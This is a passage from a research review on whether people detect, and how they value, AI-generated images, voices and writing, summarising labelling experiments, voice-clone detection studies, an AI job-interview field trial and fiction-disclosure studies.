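7 − *P*<sub>A</sub> > 10 − *P*<sub>H</sub>, or in other words *P*<sub>H</sub> − *P*<sub>A</sub> > 3.

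Suppose a human print costs 8 and leaves the buyer 2 better off, while an AI print at 6 would leave them only 1 better off. They buy the human print. At 5 the AI print is an equally good deal, and at 4 they switch to it. The buyer then accepts the AI print without being indifferent, because they would still choose the human print if the prices were the same. Strict indifference is the special case in which the premium for human work is zero. AI can replace human work without it if the saving is larger than the premium, which is 3 in this example.

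A cheap AI print can also sell without replacing a human one. Someone who would never pay 12 for the human print might pay 4 for the AI print, and no artist would lose a sale.

Buyers differ, so an average premium can mislead. Suppose ten buyers would pay premiums of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 20 for a human-made print. The average is 4, but if the AI print is 4 cheaper, seven of the ten will choose it, because one buyer accounts for half of the total. To predict how many people will switch, researchers need the whole distribution. Todasco and Cesare found a small average penalty, but also signs that readers were divided. Readers who disliked AI were more willing to recommend a story with the human name on it, while readers who liked AI showed no such preference.

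Prices also give researchers a sensible way to decide how small a premium must be to count as negligible. In an equivalence test, they can set the margin at the amount buyers would save by choosing the AI version.

### Human and AI work side by side

How much people care that a work is AI-made may also depend on whether they see it alongside human work. Neef and colleagues (2024), in *AI & Society*, noticed that experiments showing each participant both kinds of art had tended to find a bias against AI, while most of those showing only one kind had not.

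One study showed 952 people in Germany 20 digital pictures, all made with the image generator Midjourney. One group read that AI had made all the pictures, and another read that human artists had. Two more groups saw ten pictures labeled as AI-made and ten labeled as human-made, with the labels swapped between the groups. Everyone rated how attractive the pictures were and said whether they would buy them.

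The two groups that saw only one label gave similar average purchase ratings, 3.17 for human-labelled pictures and 3.07 for AI-labelled ones. The gap was wider in the mixed groups, which saw both labels, at 3.31 to 3.09 in one comparison and 3.45 to 3.15 in the other. AI-labelled pictures were rated about the same in the mixed groups as in the single-label group, but human-labelled ones were rated higher. Neef and colleagues therefore describe the result as a bias in favour of humans, not against AI.

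The data don't establish that the bias appears only in mixed sets. Among people who saw only one label, the gap in purchase ratings was 0.08 standard deviations (95% interval −0.10 to 0.27). That interval includes the gaps in the mixed groups, 0.19 and 0.23, so a similar bias could have gone undetected in the single-label groups. The rise in ratings for human-labelled pictures is better supported because it appeared in both sets of pictures and on both questions, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

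Mitrevska and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues on Airbnb profiles. People trusted a profile less if they thought AI had written it, but only when they believed the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing. The second set of buyers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment all knew that the games came from both humans and AI, but labelling each game had no detectable effect on their bids. Those buyers were spending money, whereas Neef and colleagues asked about buying pictures that had no price.

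The more informative format depends on the market. Patients on hold to a dentist hear one voice and have no human alternative to compare it with, so an experiment with a single label is the better guide to their reaction. Audiobook shoppers may see human and AI narrators on the same page, which is closer to experiments with mixed groups.

### Whether the label works

Some participants never take in the label. Of Todasco and Cesare's 300 participants, 43 could not say afterwards who the author was supposed to be, even though the line had appeared directly above the story. If researchers keep these people in the analysis, they will probably underestimate the penalty. Todasco and Cesare excluded them, as planned, but 27% of people failed the check in one of the six combinations of label and story, against 12% elsewhere, so the remaining groups were no longer quite random. A more prominent label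 reduces the problem. The second experiment in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) repeated the label on every page and added a small icon of a person or a robot. Buyers in the games experiment correctly recalled 92.8% of the labels.

People can remember a label without believing it. If a fifth of the people in each group privately assume the opposite of what the label says, a true penalty of 1 point would show up as only 0.6. This is because some people in the "human" group would think they are judging AI work, and some in the "AI" group would think they are judging a person's.

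Researchers can check belief indirectly. Todasco and Cesare asked readers how long the author had spent on the story. The typical estimate was 148 minutes under the human name and 6 minutes under Claude's, so the labels changed what most readers thought. Readers who saw no author line estimated 75 minutes. People who aren't told the origin of an item still form a view about it, so an unlabelled item is not a neutral baseline. In the games experiment, buyers who saw no labels put the chance that a human had designed a game at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the human ones.

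Participants who read "AI-generated" and then have to rate a picture's beauty can also easily guess what the experiment is about. They might mark the picture down because the researchers seem to expect it, or mark it up to appear fair-minded. Neef and colleagues excluded only two people for correctly identifying the study's purpose, but people can suspect a purpose without being able to describe it precisely. Real payments help reduce this problem, because anyone who bids to please the researchers risks having to pay real money.

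Even a label that everyone notices and believes differs from how people often come to suspect AI in daily life. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews, where readers form suspicions without a reliable label. Researchers can assign labels at random, but suspicion depends on the book. If a reader suspects a book because its prose is repetitive, it is hard to know whether a bad review reflects a dislike of AI or of repetitive prose. Liking a work can also affect whether people suspect it. Chen and colleagues found that people tended to credit the pictures they liked to human artists, whatever the true source, so people may be least likely to suspect the AI work they like best.

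It also matters when people learn that AI was the author. Chen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people lower their ratings when they learn this after forming a first impression. Todasco and Cesare's readers saw the author's name before reading, whereas the widow already treasured her condolence letter when she found out about the chatbot.

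## Can listeners tell AI voices apart, and do they mind them?

*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) describes how synthetic speech first became natural enough for consumers to choose to use digital assistants, and only later natural enough to sometimes deceive listeners. The two thresholds are still separate for voice. In recent experiments, listeners could barely tell some AI voices from real ones but easily recognised others, and most job applicants who had the choice picked an openly artificial interviewer.

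### Clones and generic voices

Software invents a generic AI voice to fit a description, such as a young British woman, while a voice clone copies a particular person's voice from a recording. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, compared both kinds with human speech in October 2024, using tools from ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic speech.

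The researchers recorded 40 people reading a sentence aloud. For each person, they made a generic AI voice of the same gender and accent, and a clone based on about four minutes of that person's speech. Fifty listeners in the UK heard the human voices mixed with the generic ones, and another 50 heard the same human voices mixed with the clones. They first rated how trustworthy and how dominant each voice sounded, without knowing that any were artificial. The researchers then told them that some were AI-generated, and asked them to rate how real each voice sounded and to label it as human or AI.

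Listeners called the generic voices human 41% of the time and the real people 81%, so they could usually hear a difference (d′ = 1.30). They called the clones human 58% of the time and the real people 62%, so they could barely tell them apart (d′ = 0.10). Realness ratings followed the same pattern. Out of 100, generic voices averaged 45 and the real people they were compared with averaged 64, while clones averaged 57 and the real people 58.

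That d′ of 0.10 did not differ significantly from zero, and the listeners' scores were close enough together that the true average is unlikely to be much above 0.2, or about 54% correct. The clones would therefore probably pass an equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points, at least for these 40 speakers. The clones varied a lot, with some sounding more real than the person they copied and others much less.

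Another 50 listeners heard all three kinds of voice together, and judged 70% of the clones, 72% of the real people and 39% of the generic voices to be human. The human recordings were the same in all three experiments, but listeners judged 81% of them human in the first, 62% in the second and 72% in the third, depending on which other voices they heard. Listeners seem more likely to doubt real speakers when they also hear convincing fakes.

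Lavan and colleagues probably helped the clones by removing breaths, hesitations and background noise from every recording, human or artificial. They wanted ideal examples of both. The editing kept stray glitches from revealing which voices were AI, but it also removed cues that listeners use to recognise a human voice.

Listeners were better at telling clones from real voices in an earlier test of the same company's cloning tool. Barrington and colleagues used recordings of 220 people, who partly read aloud and partly spoke freely, and cloned each voice from two short recordings. Listeners called 67% of the real clips and 39% of the clones real, a d′ of about 0.7. Both the recordings and the cloning differed from those in Lavan and colleagues' experiment, so the gap between the results can't be attributed to better technology.

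Barrington and colleagues also tested whether a clone can pass as a particular person, which matters more to a scammer. They played pairs of clips to 304 other listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, listeners said "same person" about 80% of the time. They typically said so only 11% of the time for two different people with similar voices, so they weren't just agreeing to everything. An unsuspecting listener can mistake a clone for the real speaker, even if the same listener might have recognized it as AI when asked.

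### Later voices and longer conversations

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), a small experiment on phone scams, seems to show the most dramatic failure to detect AI voices. In it, 22 Americans heard the first 10 to 15 seconds of 16 simulated scam calls. Two generic voices from the company Play.ht read half of the calls, and two men read the other half, using the same scripts. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, which the paper describes as significantly below chance.

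But the listeners could also answer "unsure", and the researchers counted that as wrong. Someone who said "unsure" for a quarter of the clips and guessed the rest would score 37.5% on average. The paper's d′ was about zero, which suggests guessing rather than consistent mistakes. There were four speakers in total, so the result also depends heavily on how those particular men and AI voices sounded.

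The listeners' explanations are more informative than their score. Many took an "um", a pause or a stumble as proof that a speaker was human, but the researchers had also written these into the AI voices' scripts. Others suspected that voices that sounded too smooth were AI, including some that belonged to real people.

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, tested a far wider range of voices in an online game with 1,768 players. The voices came from 138 systems, including older research models and commercial products such as those of ElevenLabs. Players heard one clip at a time, called it real or fake, and then learned the answer. They caught 71% of the fakes, almost the same as the 73% in a 2021 version of the game, but recognised only 64% of the real recordings, down from 73%. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse than in 2021 at hearing the flaws in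 synthetic speech, but have become more suspicious of all speech.

Signal detection theory suggests that players became more suspicious and that the fakes became harder to tell from real clips. Calculated from the two pairs of percentages, d′, which measures how well players could tell the clips apart, fell from about 1.2 to about 0.9. If players had only become more suspicious, they would have caught around 80% of the fakes, but they caught no more than in 2021. Some of the real clips also came from collections that did not exist in 2021, so the comparison can't show how much listeners changed.

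Detection rates also varied widely around the average. Players caught 77% of the fakes from one family of research systems but only 61% of those from commercial services, the voices the public is most likely to hear. Even 61% is some way above guessing.

With practice, players' accuracy rose from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after the fifteenth, then levelled off. With less feedback, listeners may not improve. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make them better at identifying those voices. Being good at spotting fake photographs does not help much either, since *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* found no single ability behind both skills.

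The newest voices in these studies come from Qwen3-TTS, a speech model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (October 2026), Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues played listeners a real clip from a recorded meeting and a clone speaking the same words, and asked which was real. With the better of two cloning methods, listeners chose the Qwen3-TTS clone in 36% of rounds. A rate of 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. They chose clones from three older systems in at most 9% of rounds.

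There were only three listeners, all from the same workplace, so the exact figure means little. All three noticed that the real recordings contained background sounds, such as other people talking, and two listened for breathing and microphone noise. They also heard real speakers speed up and slow down, while the clones kept a steady pace. A clean recording of one sentence contains very few of these cues, which helps explain why Lavan and colleagues' clones did so well.

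Listeners have much more to go on when an AI voice takes part in a live conversation. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people talking to nine AI systems that listen and speak, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5. Most of the conversations lasted 20 to 60 seconds. Another 397 people heard these recordings alongside conversations between humans, and judged whether the second speaker was a person. They judged the AI systems to be human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system, and judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

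The researchers had made it easier for the AI systems to pass as human. They evened out the pauses, threw away conversations in which the AI revealed that it was an AI, and removed many human conversations with interruptions, which most of the systems could not imitate. The AI speakers kept track of the conversation nearly as well as people did, but flat rhythm, misplaced stress, too little emotion and a lack of "um"s gave them away. Ordinary text-to-speech software reading a written dialogue passed as human more often than most of the conversational systems, so the sound of the voice was only part of the problem.

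| Study | AI voices tested | AI called human | People called human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | ElevenLabs clones, by 2024 | 39% | 67% | 0.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues | ElevenLabs generic voices, October 2024 | 41% | 81% | 1.3 |
| Lavan and colleagues | ElevenLabs clones, October 2024 | 58% | 62% | 0.1 |
| Li and colleagues | Nine conversational systems, 2025 | 7–31% | 70–87% | 1.0–2.6 |
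| Müller and Choong | Commercial services, up to 2026 | 39% | 64% | 0.65 |
| Baroudi and colleagues | Qwen3-TTS clones, 2026 | 36% (in pairs) | 64% (in pairs) | 0.5 |

Apart from Lavan and colleagues' figures, the d′ values in the table are calculated from the pooled percentages, with the usual correction for pairs in the last row. They don't fall steadily over time, and they depend more on the AI's task than on its date. AI passes most easily as human in a cleaned-up sentence and least easily in a conversation. The conversational systems in Li and colleagues' experiment date from 2025, though, and their successors may well do better.

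### Liking a voice without a label

Before they knew that any of the voices were artificial, Lavan and colleagues' listeners rated the generic AI voices as more trustworthy than the human ones (58 against 54 out of 100) and much more dominant (58 against 40), even though they later identified these AI voices fairly well. The clones scored 59 for trustworthiness against 57 for the human voices, a difference that could be chance, and were rated slightly more dominant.

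Those ratings are close to a blind preference, and they compare AI with members of the public reading a set sentence. A professional is a fairer comparison for a commercial AI voice. Diel, Bäuerle and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors*, a study of guided mindfulness exercises of the kind a clinic might give to patients. A voice actress had made studio recordings of texts written by psychotherapists. Two calm ElevenLabs voices read the same texts and others written by OpenAI's ChatGPT, and an older synthetic voice from Google read some of the ChatGPT texts.

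Ninety-three people in Germany each listened to 18 half-minute clips. After every clip they said whether they would try, use and recommend such a service, and whether they thought the voice was a human or an AI. Listeners were as willing to use the service with the ElevenLabs voices as with the actress, whoever had written the text. They took the ElevenLabs voices for human slightly more often than they did the actress, a mild case of hyperrealism. Willingness was about one and a half standard deviations lower for the older synthetic voice.

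This is good news for a clinic that wants to save on recording, but it doesn't show that listeners are indifferent to AI voices, because nobody told them which voices were artificial. The listeners also only stated an intention and didn't do the exercises. Diel and colleagues found no significant difference from the actress, but they hadn't decided in advance how large a shortfall would matter.

Their second experiment suggests that choosing the right AI voice matters as much as using a human one. Another 50 people heard ChatGPT's exercises in either the calm voices or two excitable ones from the same company. They were much less willing to use the service with the excitable voices, found them eerier, and less often took them for human. A publisher or clinic that tests only one badly chosen AI voice could easily conclude that listeners dislike AI voices in general.

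### The job-interview trial

The largest experiment on voices that people know are artificial took place in real hiring. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for American and European clients. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and randomly divided the 67,056 eligible applicants into three groups. It assigned 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter and 40,103 to one with an AI voice agent called Anna, and let the other 13,396 choose.

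Anna followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, asking about experience, education and career goals and following up on the answers. At the start of each call, it told applicants that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would evaluate the interview and make the hiring decision. Applicants then took a standardised test of language and reasoning. In every group, a human recruiter decided whom to hire based on the interview and the test scores.

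Most of the firm's recruiters did not expect Anna to do better than they did, and only 15% predicted a higher rate of job offers. The results, as shares of all applicants in each group, were:

| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 9.73% | 8.70% | +12% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% | +18% |
| Still employed a month later | 5.42% | 4.62% | +17% |

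With samples this large, chance is very unlikely to explain any of the three differences. The extra hires do not seem to have been worse workers. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

The higher offer rate reflects recruiters' judgments more than applicants' feelings. Anna's interviews typically covered nine topics, compared with five for human recruiters, who more often cut an interview short when an applicant failed to meet some requirement. Recruiters therefore had more information about the applicants Anna interviewed. They also rated Anna's interviews higher, at an average of 2.01 out of 3, compared with 1.90 for the ones they had conducted themselves. They knew which interviews Anna had conducted, so part of this gap may come from people judging a recording more kindly than a conversation they took part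 in. The applicants Anna interviewed did not do better on the standardised tests, and their language scores were slightly lower.

Applicants' behavior is better evidence of acceptance. In 5% of Anna's interviews the applicant refused to continue with an AI, and in another 7% the system failed. Among applicants offered a job, 92.1% accepted after an interview with Anna, compared with 93.6% after a human interview. That difference falls just short of statistical significance, and the data are consistent with anything from no loss to a loss of about three percentage points. Of the applicants who accepted, 73% of those Anna interviewed started the job, compared with 69% of those interviewed by a human.

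The firm also sent a survey, which 14% of those invited completed. The two groups gave similar answers about whether they would recommend the company to a friend and how stressful and comfortable they found the interview. Applicants interviewed by Anna rated the conversation as significantly less natural. About 3% of them reported gender discrimination, compared with about 6% of those interviewed by a human, although these percentages are based on a few dozen people.

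### Why did 78% choose the AI?

In the group that could choose, 78% of those who made a choice picked Anna. People seem to prefer the machine, but this wasn't the equal comparison that the definition of indifference used here requires. Anna could interview someone at any hour, including immediately after the invitation arrived.

Convenience seems to explain part of the result. Among people who applied online and interviewed by phone, 82% chose Anna, compared with 69% of those who walked into a recruitment office and were already on the premises. For online applicants who went on to get the job, the typical wait between applying and the interview was about 8 hours with Anna and 12 with a human. The average wait was 0.6 days with Anna and 1.9 with a human, because a few people waited a long time for a recruiter. Applicants probably didn't know that the time saved would disappear later, when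 recruiters took longer to review Anna's interviews. The time from application to first day was typically 22 days with Anna and 19 with a human.

The way the firm asked the question may also have favoured Anna. If applicants did not respond to the invitation in time, Anna phoned them, explained the process and asked which interviewer they wanted. Someone already on the phone with the AI might find it easier to continue than to arrange another call.

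Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone* quotes Jabarian as saying that the choice is "not just a convenience issue". The walk-in figure gives that some support, since a clear majority chose the AI even with recruiters in the building. Most survey respondents had chosen Anna whether they expected AI to help or harm them at work, though the share was higher among those who expected a positive effect (77%) than among those who expected harm (65%).

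Some applicants may also have thought they would come across better to a machine. Those who chose Anna scored lower on the language test (3.1 against 3.4 out of 6) and on the analytical test (47.5 against 49.8 out of 100) than those who chose a human. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up paper by Jabarian and the economist Pëllumb Reshidi, who treat the choice as a signal of ability. Applicants pick the interviewer with whom they expect to look stronger, so an employer can learn something from the choice that the interview may not reveal.

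Using data from the trial, Jabarian and Reshidi modelled three situations:

- If employers ignore the signal, applicants gain from being able to choose and the firm loses, because it hires more people, including more weak matches.
- If employers use the signal and applicants don't realise it, hiring becomes more accurate. Strong applicants benefit and weaker ones lose out.
- If both sides know that the choice matters, firms and strong applicants gain slightly, and weaker applicants are still worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random.

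These are predictions from a model, and nobody has yet observed applicants who know that employers will draw conclusions from their choice. Such applicants might well choose differently, because picking Anna would then suggest low ability. The 78% measures a preference formed when applicants had little reason to think their choice would count against them.

Their choice also doesn't show what they thought of Anna's voice, because most of them chose before hearing it. The survey's lower rating for naturalness came from people who had heard it. To find out whether they minded the experience, the firm would have to offer them a second interview, with Anna and a human equally available, and see who chose Anna again.

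### When disclosure drives people away

An earlier field experiment found nearly the opposite reaction. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from a chatbot or from human workers. When the bot did not say it was a bot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it said so before the conversation began, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curter and thought the same bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

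The sales bot did its job as well as a good human when customers didn't know it was a bot, but lost most of its value when they did. Anna kept its value even though applicants knew it was an AI. The six years between the two may explain some of the difference, since far more people had talked to capable AI by 2025. But the situations also differed. A customer who hangs up on a sales call loses nothing, while an applicant who hangs up on Anna may lose a job. Applicants also knew that a person would make the hiring decision, and they had approached the company, whereas the sales bot had called the customers.

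Jabarian and Henkel themselves cite a debt collection experiment by Choi and colleagues (2025), which found AI callers less effective than humans at getting people to pay. In debt collection, as in sales, the caller wants something that the other person would rather not give.

The interview trial also can't measure a disclosure penalty, because Anna always identified itself as an AI. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* describes a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers that did vary disclosure in hiring, though not with voices. Participation was about a quarter lower among jobseekers told that AI would match them with employers than among those told that a human would do it or those told nothing about the matching.

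The two hiring results are compatible. The people in the interview trial had already applied when the firm assigned them an interviewer, so anyone put off by the idea of AI in hiring may never have entered the sample.

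## Can readers tell AI writing apart, and do they mind it?

Most readers can't reliably tell AI writing from human writing, although the frequent chatbot users in Russell and colleagues' study could. In blind comparisons, readers often prefer the AI's version. Labeling a text as AI-written lowers ratings a little for fiction and a great deal for personal messages, but so far it hasn't measurably changed what readers will pay.

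### Poems by people who stopped writing long ago

The best-known test of AI writing used poetry. Porter and Machery (2024) collected five poems by each of ten English-language poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky, and had ChatGPT 3.5 write five more in the style of each. They kept the first five poems it produced instead of picking the best. Each of 1,634 participants read ten poems, five by one poet and five imitations of that poet, and said whether a human or an AI had written each.

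Participants were right 46.6% of the time (d′ of about −0.17). With more than 16,000 judgments, that is significantly worse than guessing, but the gap from 50% is small enough that the result would probably pass an equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points. Nine in ten participants read poetry a few times a year or less. Those who knew more about poetry did no better, and those who felt more confident did slightly worse. Rhyme may partly explain the errors, because participants seemed to take it as a sign of a human poet, but 89% of the AI's poems rhymed throughout, against 40% of the human ones.

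In a second experiment, 696 other people rated ten poems on 14 qualities, using a seven-point scale. One group believed that professional poets had written all the poems, another believed that an AI had, and a third had no information. This crossed design put both kinds of poem under both labels. The AI label lowered ratings of overall quality by 0.81 points compared with the human label, about half a standard deviation. But the AI's poems scored 1.05 points higher than the human ones, and the group with no information also preferred the AI's poems, according to a press release on Nature Asia. These readers minded AI authorship, but if the AI label lowers ratings of both kinds of poem equally, they would still rate an honestly labelled AI poem about 0.2 points above an honestly labelled human one.

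The estimate of the label's effect is more reliable than the comparison of quality. The second experiment used only one poem per poet, so the real poems came from five poets and the imitations copied five others. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences in how easy the poets are to read. Porter and Machery suggest that people who seldom read poetry like the AI's plain statements of theme and emotion, and mistake the difficulty of a real poem for a machine's incoherence.

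The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the study soon after it appeared, in a reply titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024). His criticism is compatible with the study's findings, because blind preference depends on who is choosing. A poem can please occasional readers and still be bad by a specialist's standards.

### Answers, adverts and other practical writing

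People read most practical writing for what it tells them, so they may care less about who wrote it. In *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, a study of messages for people trying to lose weight, readers judged 50% of the AI messages and 62.5% of the human messages to be human-written, a d′ of about 0.3. They rated the human messages as slightly more helpful. In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, by contrast, 21 raters compared AI-written titles with the published ones for 50 papers from leading medical journals and preferred the AI's title 62% of the time.

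*Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025) describes an experiment with answers to popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, such as "What started WWII?" Each of 846 participants saw five questions, each with one answer from a person and one from an AI model, and chose between the two answers. Half could see which answer came from the AI.

People mostly chose the AI's answers whether or not they could see the source, so the reversal the paper's title suggests didn't occur. Knowing the source raised the odds of choosing the human answer by about 12%, or less than three percentage points in probability. This shift is uncertain because the researchers calculated its margin of error by grouping participants by gender, and the method is unreliable with so few groups. The AI's answers were also 22% to 50% longer on average, so participants may simply have preferred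 more detail.

A similar pattern appears in advertising copy. For *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023), ten professionals from a large consulting firm wrote short adverts for products such as an air fryer, and messages for campaigns such as one encouraging people to wash their hands more. ChatGPT-4 did the same tasks, and the researchers used its first attempts. They also created mixed versions, in which a professional finalised the AI's draft or the AI finalised a professional's.

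Then 1,203 people rated the texts. Each saw only one type and rated how satisfied they would be with it as the seller. When people weren't told the source, satisfaction averaged 5.29 out of 7 for the AI's copy and 4.93 for the professionals'. Correct labels raised satisfaction with the professionals' copy by 0.09 and the amount people said they would pay for it by about a fifth. They lowered satisfaction with the AI's copy by 0.05, which could easily be chance. The labels therefore cut the AI's lead in satisfaction from 0.36 to about 0.22.

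Zhang and Gosline conclude that people favour humans and are not averse to AI, but their evidence for the favouritism is stronger than their evidence against the aversion. The result for the AI label is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.15 points to a gain of 0.05, so the AI label may have lowered ratings as much as the human label raised them. The human label also signalled expertise, because participants had read that the writers came from one of the world's best consulting firms. Zhang and Gosline tried to rule out an effect of prestige by giving another group the same introduction without saying who wrote which text, and ratings did not rise. But readers might well give a text extra credit only when they know that an expert wrote that particular text.

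Still, the pattern resembles what Neef and colleagues found for pictures, where labeling a work as human-made raised its ratings more than labeling it as AI-made lowered them.

### Expert writers against models trained on books

A good novelist is harder to beat than a consultant writing an advert, and the readers who rated Porter and Machery's poems were not experts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, set a harder test on both counts. Their human writers were Master of Fine Arts (MFA) graduates of leading US creative-writing programmes. These writers and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie.

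Readers saw two unlabeled passages, one human and one AI, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The readers were 28 MFA-trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online.

At first the AI models had only written instructions and a few examples to work from. For 30 of the authors, the researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, which means that they trained it further, on each author's complete works. The share of pairs in which the AI passage won was roughly:

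| Readers | Instructions only: style | Instructions only: quality | Fine-tuned: style | Fine-tuned: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| College-educated | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

The paper's headline figures are odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. The odds ratio of 8.16 for the fine-tuned model's style among the MFA-trained readers corresponds to the AI winning 74% of pairs, not eight out of nine. The ratio divides the AI's odds of winning by the human's odds of winning the same pairs, so it is the square of the AI's odds. The percentages for models with instructions only also come from converting odds ratios this way.

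Experts usually rejected the AI's ordinary prose, whereas general readers slightly preferred it to the work of trained writers. Scores from Pangram, a program that detects AI text, help explain the difference. The more machine-like a passage scored, the less the experts liked it, and clichés accounted for part of that effect. General readers were much less sensitive to these signs of AI writing. After the AI was fine-tuned, Pangram flagged only 3% of its passages, down from 97%, and the experts' objection largely disappeared.

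The experts modestly preferred the fine-tuned model's writing, and its true win rate was plausibly between about 52% and 63%. General readers preferred it more strongly on average but hardly agreed with one another about individual passages, which suggests that their tastes differed widely.

A 450-word passage is also far easier to write well than a novel. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate a median cost of $81 to train a model on an author and generate a novel's worth of raw text, but that excludes the work of turning the text into a publishable book. The models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) all date from 2024, so current models may need less special training to satisfy expert readers.

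None of the readers knew which passages came from a machine, so the study measures blind preference, not indifference.

### Sixteen attempts to understand the penalty

The first experiments on labelled fiction, run soon after ChatGPT appeared, found that the label had little effect. In *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), 1,383 Americans read a ChatGPT story about the moon landing, the Mona Lisa or the aviator Amelia Earhart. Half were told that "an author" had written it and half that ChatGPT had. The label made no significant difference to how they rated the story's quality or creativity, or how much they enjoyed it.

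In a second experiment, 1,342 people rated poems, and the AI label lowered all three ratings. The effect came mostly from poems written in the first person. The researchers suggested that people object when a machine seems to describe human experience, and that the effect might fade as people got used to AI.

Later experiments did not support that explanation. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. The poem experiment was the first of these. The next experiments with prose fiction also found a penalty, and telling the same story in the first person rather than the third made little consistent difference.

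Disclosing AI use lowered ratings by an average of 6.2% across 16 experiments, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. A story that would otherwise score 5 out of 7 would lose about 0.3 points.

The researchers spent most of the experiments trying to change the size of the penalty:

- They varied the characters. Stories about aliens drew a smaller penalty than stories about humans in one experiment, but the next experiment, with rewritten stories, produced a different pattern.
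- They asked some readers to judge a text's coherence and objective quality instead of its artistry. The penalty stayed about the same.
- They had people first read an article about AI's impressive emotional or intellectual abilities, which did not help.
- They gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture. This seemed to make the penalty worse, but two follow-up experiments failed to reproduce the effect.
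- They described the text as the work of a person using AI. Readers marked it down about as much as if an AI had written it alone.

In the final experiment, 1,572 people read winning stories from a writing competition held between 2018 and 2022. Readers who believed that an AI had written a story rated its appeal 0.39 points lower than readers who believed that a person had. The drop was the same for readers who believed that a person had written it with an AI's help. Writers who use AI only for a first draft may therefore have an incentive to hide it, because admitting it could lower their story's appeal as much as admitting that an AI wrote the whole thing.

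The stories in that experiment were award winners, so the penalty can't be a reaction to clumsy AI prose. It was associated with a belief that the writing was less authentic. For the same reason, the experiments don't show how good AI fiction is, as Raj points out in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*.

Todasco and Cesare found no reliable penalty for very short stories by Claude, but a fall of 6% is well within the uncertainty of their result, because their experiment was only large enough to detect medium-sized effects. Their unlabelled stories scored lowest, at 4.37 against 4.52 under Claude's name, which is hard to explain if readers simply dislike AI. One possibility is that any author's name, even a chatbot's, makes a text feel more finished.

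Todasco and Cesare's readers differed in their responses according to their attitudes to AI, whereas Raj and colleagues, with a far larger sample, found no consistent difference by age, gender or familiarity with AI tools. But familiarity with AI does not imply approval of it, since someone can use a chatbot every day and still not want to read its fiction.

### What readers will pay

Abel and Johnson tested whether lower ratings lead people to spend less in a December 2024 study of 654 Americans. Everyone read a short biography of the author Jason Brown and expected a story representative of his work. GPT-4 had written the story in imitation of Brown, and half of the participants learned that ChatGPT was the author. In the story, a professor struggling to finish a novel receives an email from a student who has used AI for an assignment. The text stopped just as the professor began to reply.

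Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how long, up to six minutes, they would spend typing out a text for it. The researchers used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, with an extra random draw to decide whether the money or the work offer counted. Participants rated the writing only afterwards.

Readers rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower on a quality index when it had the AI label. They found it less authentic, less atmospheric and less deserving of publication. But they offered almost exactly the same amount of money and work to finish it, with average offers differing by 0.2 cents out of about 18 cents, and by 0.04 minutes of work. They also spent about 2% less time reading the first part with the AI label, but that difference could easily be chance.

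These results make a large effect on payment unlikely. Abel and Johnson calculate that the AI label lowered offers by no more than 0.18 standard deviations. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more, so a fall of 0.28 standard deviations in ratings should reduce offers by about 1.3 cents. The experiment's margin of error was two or three cents, so it can't rule out an effect that small. The data fit the view that people complain about AI writing but pay for it anyway. They also fit the weaker claim that quality ratings affect payment only slightly, whatever the reason for the ratings.

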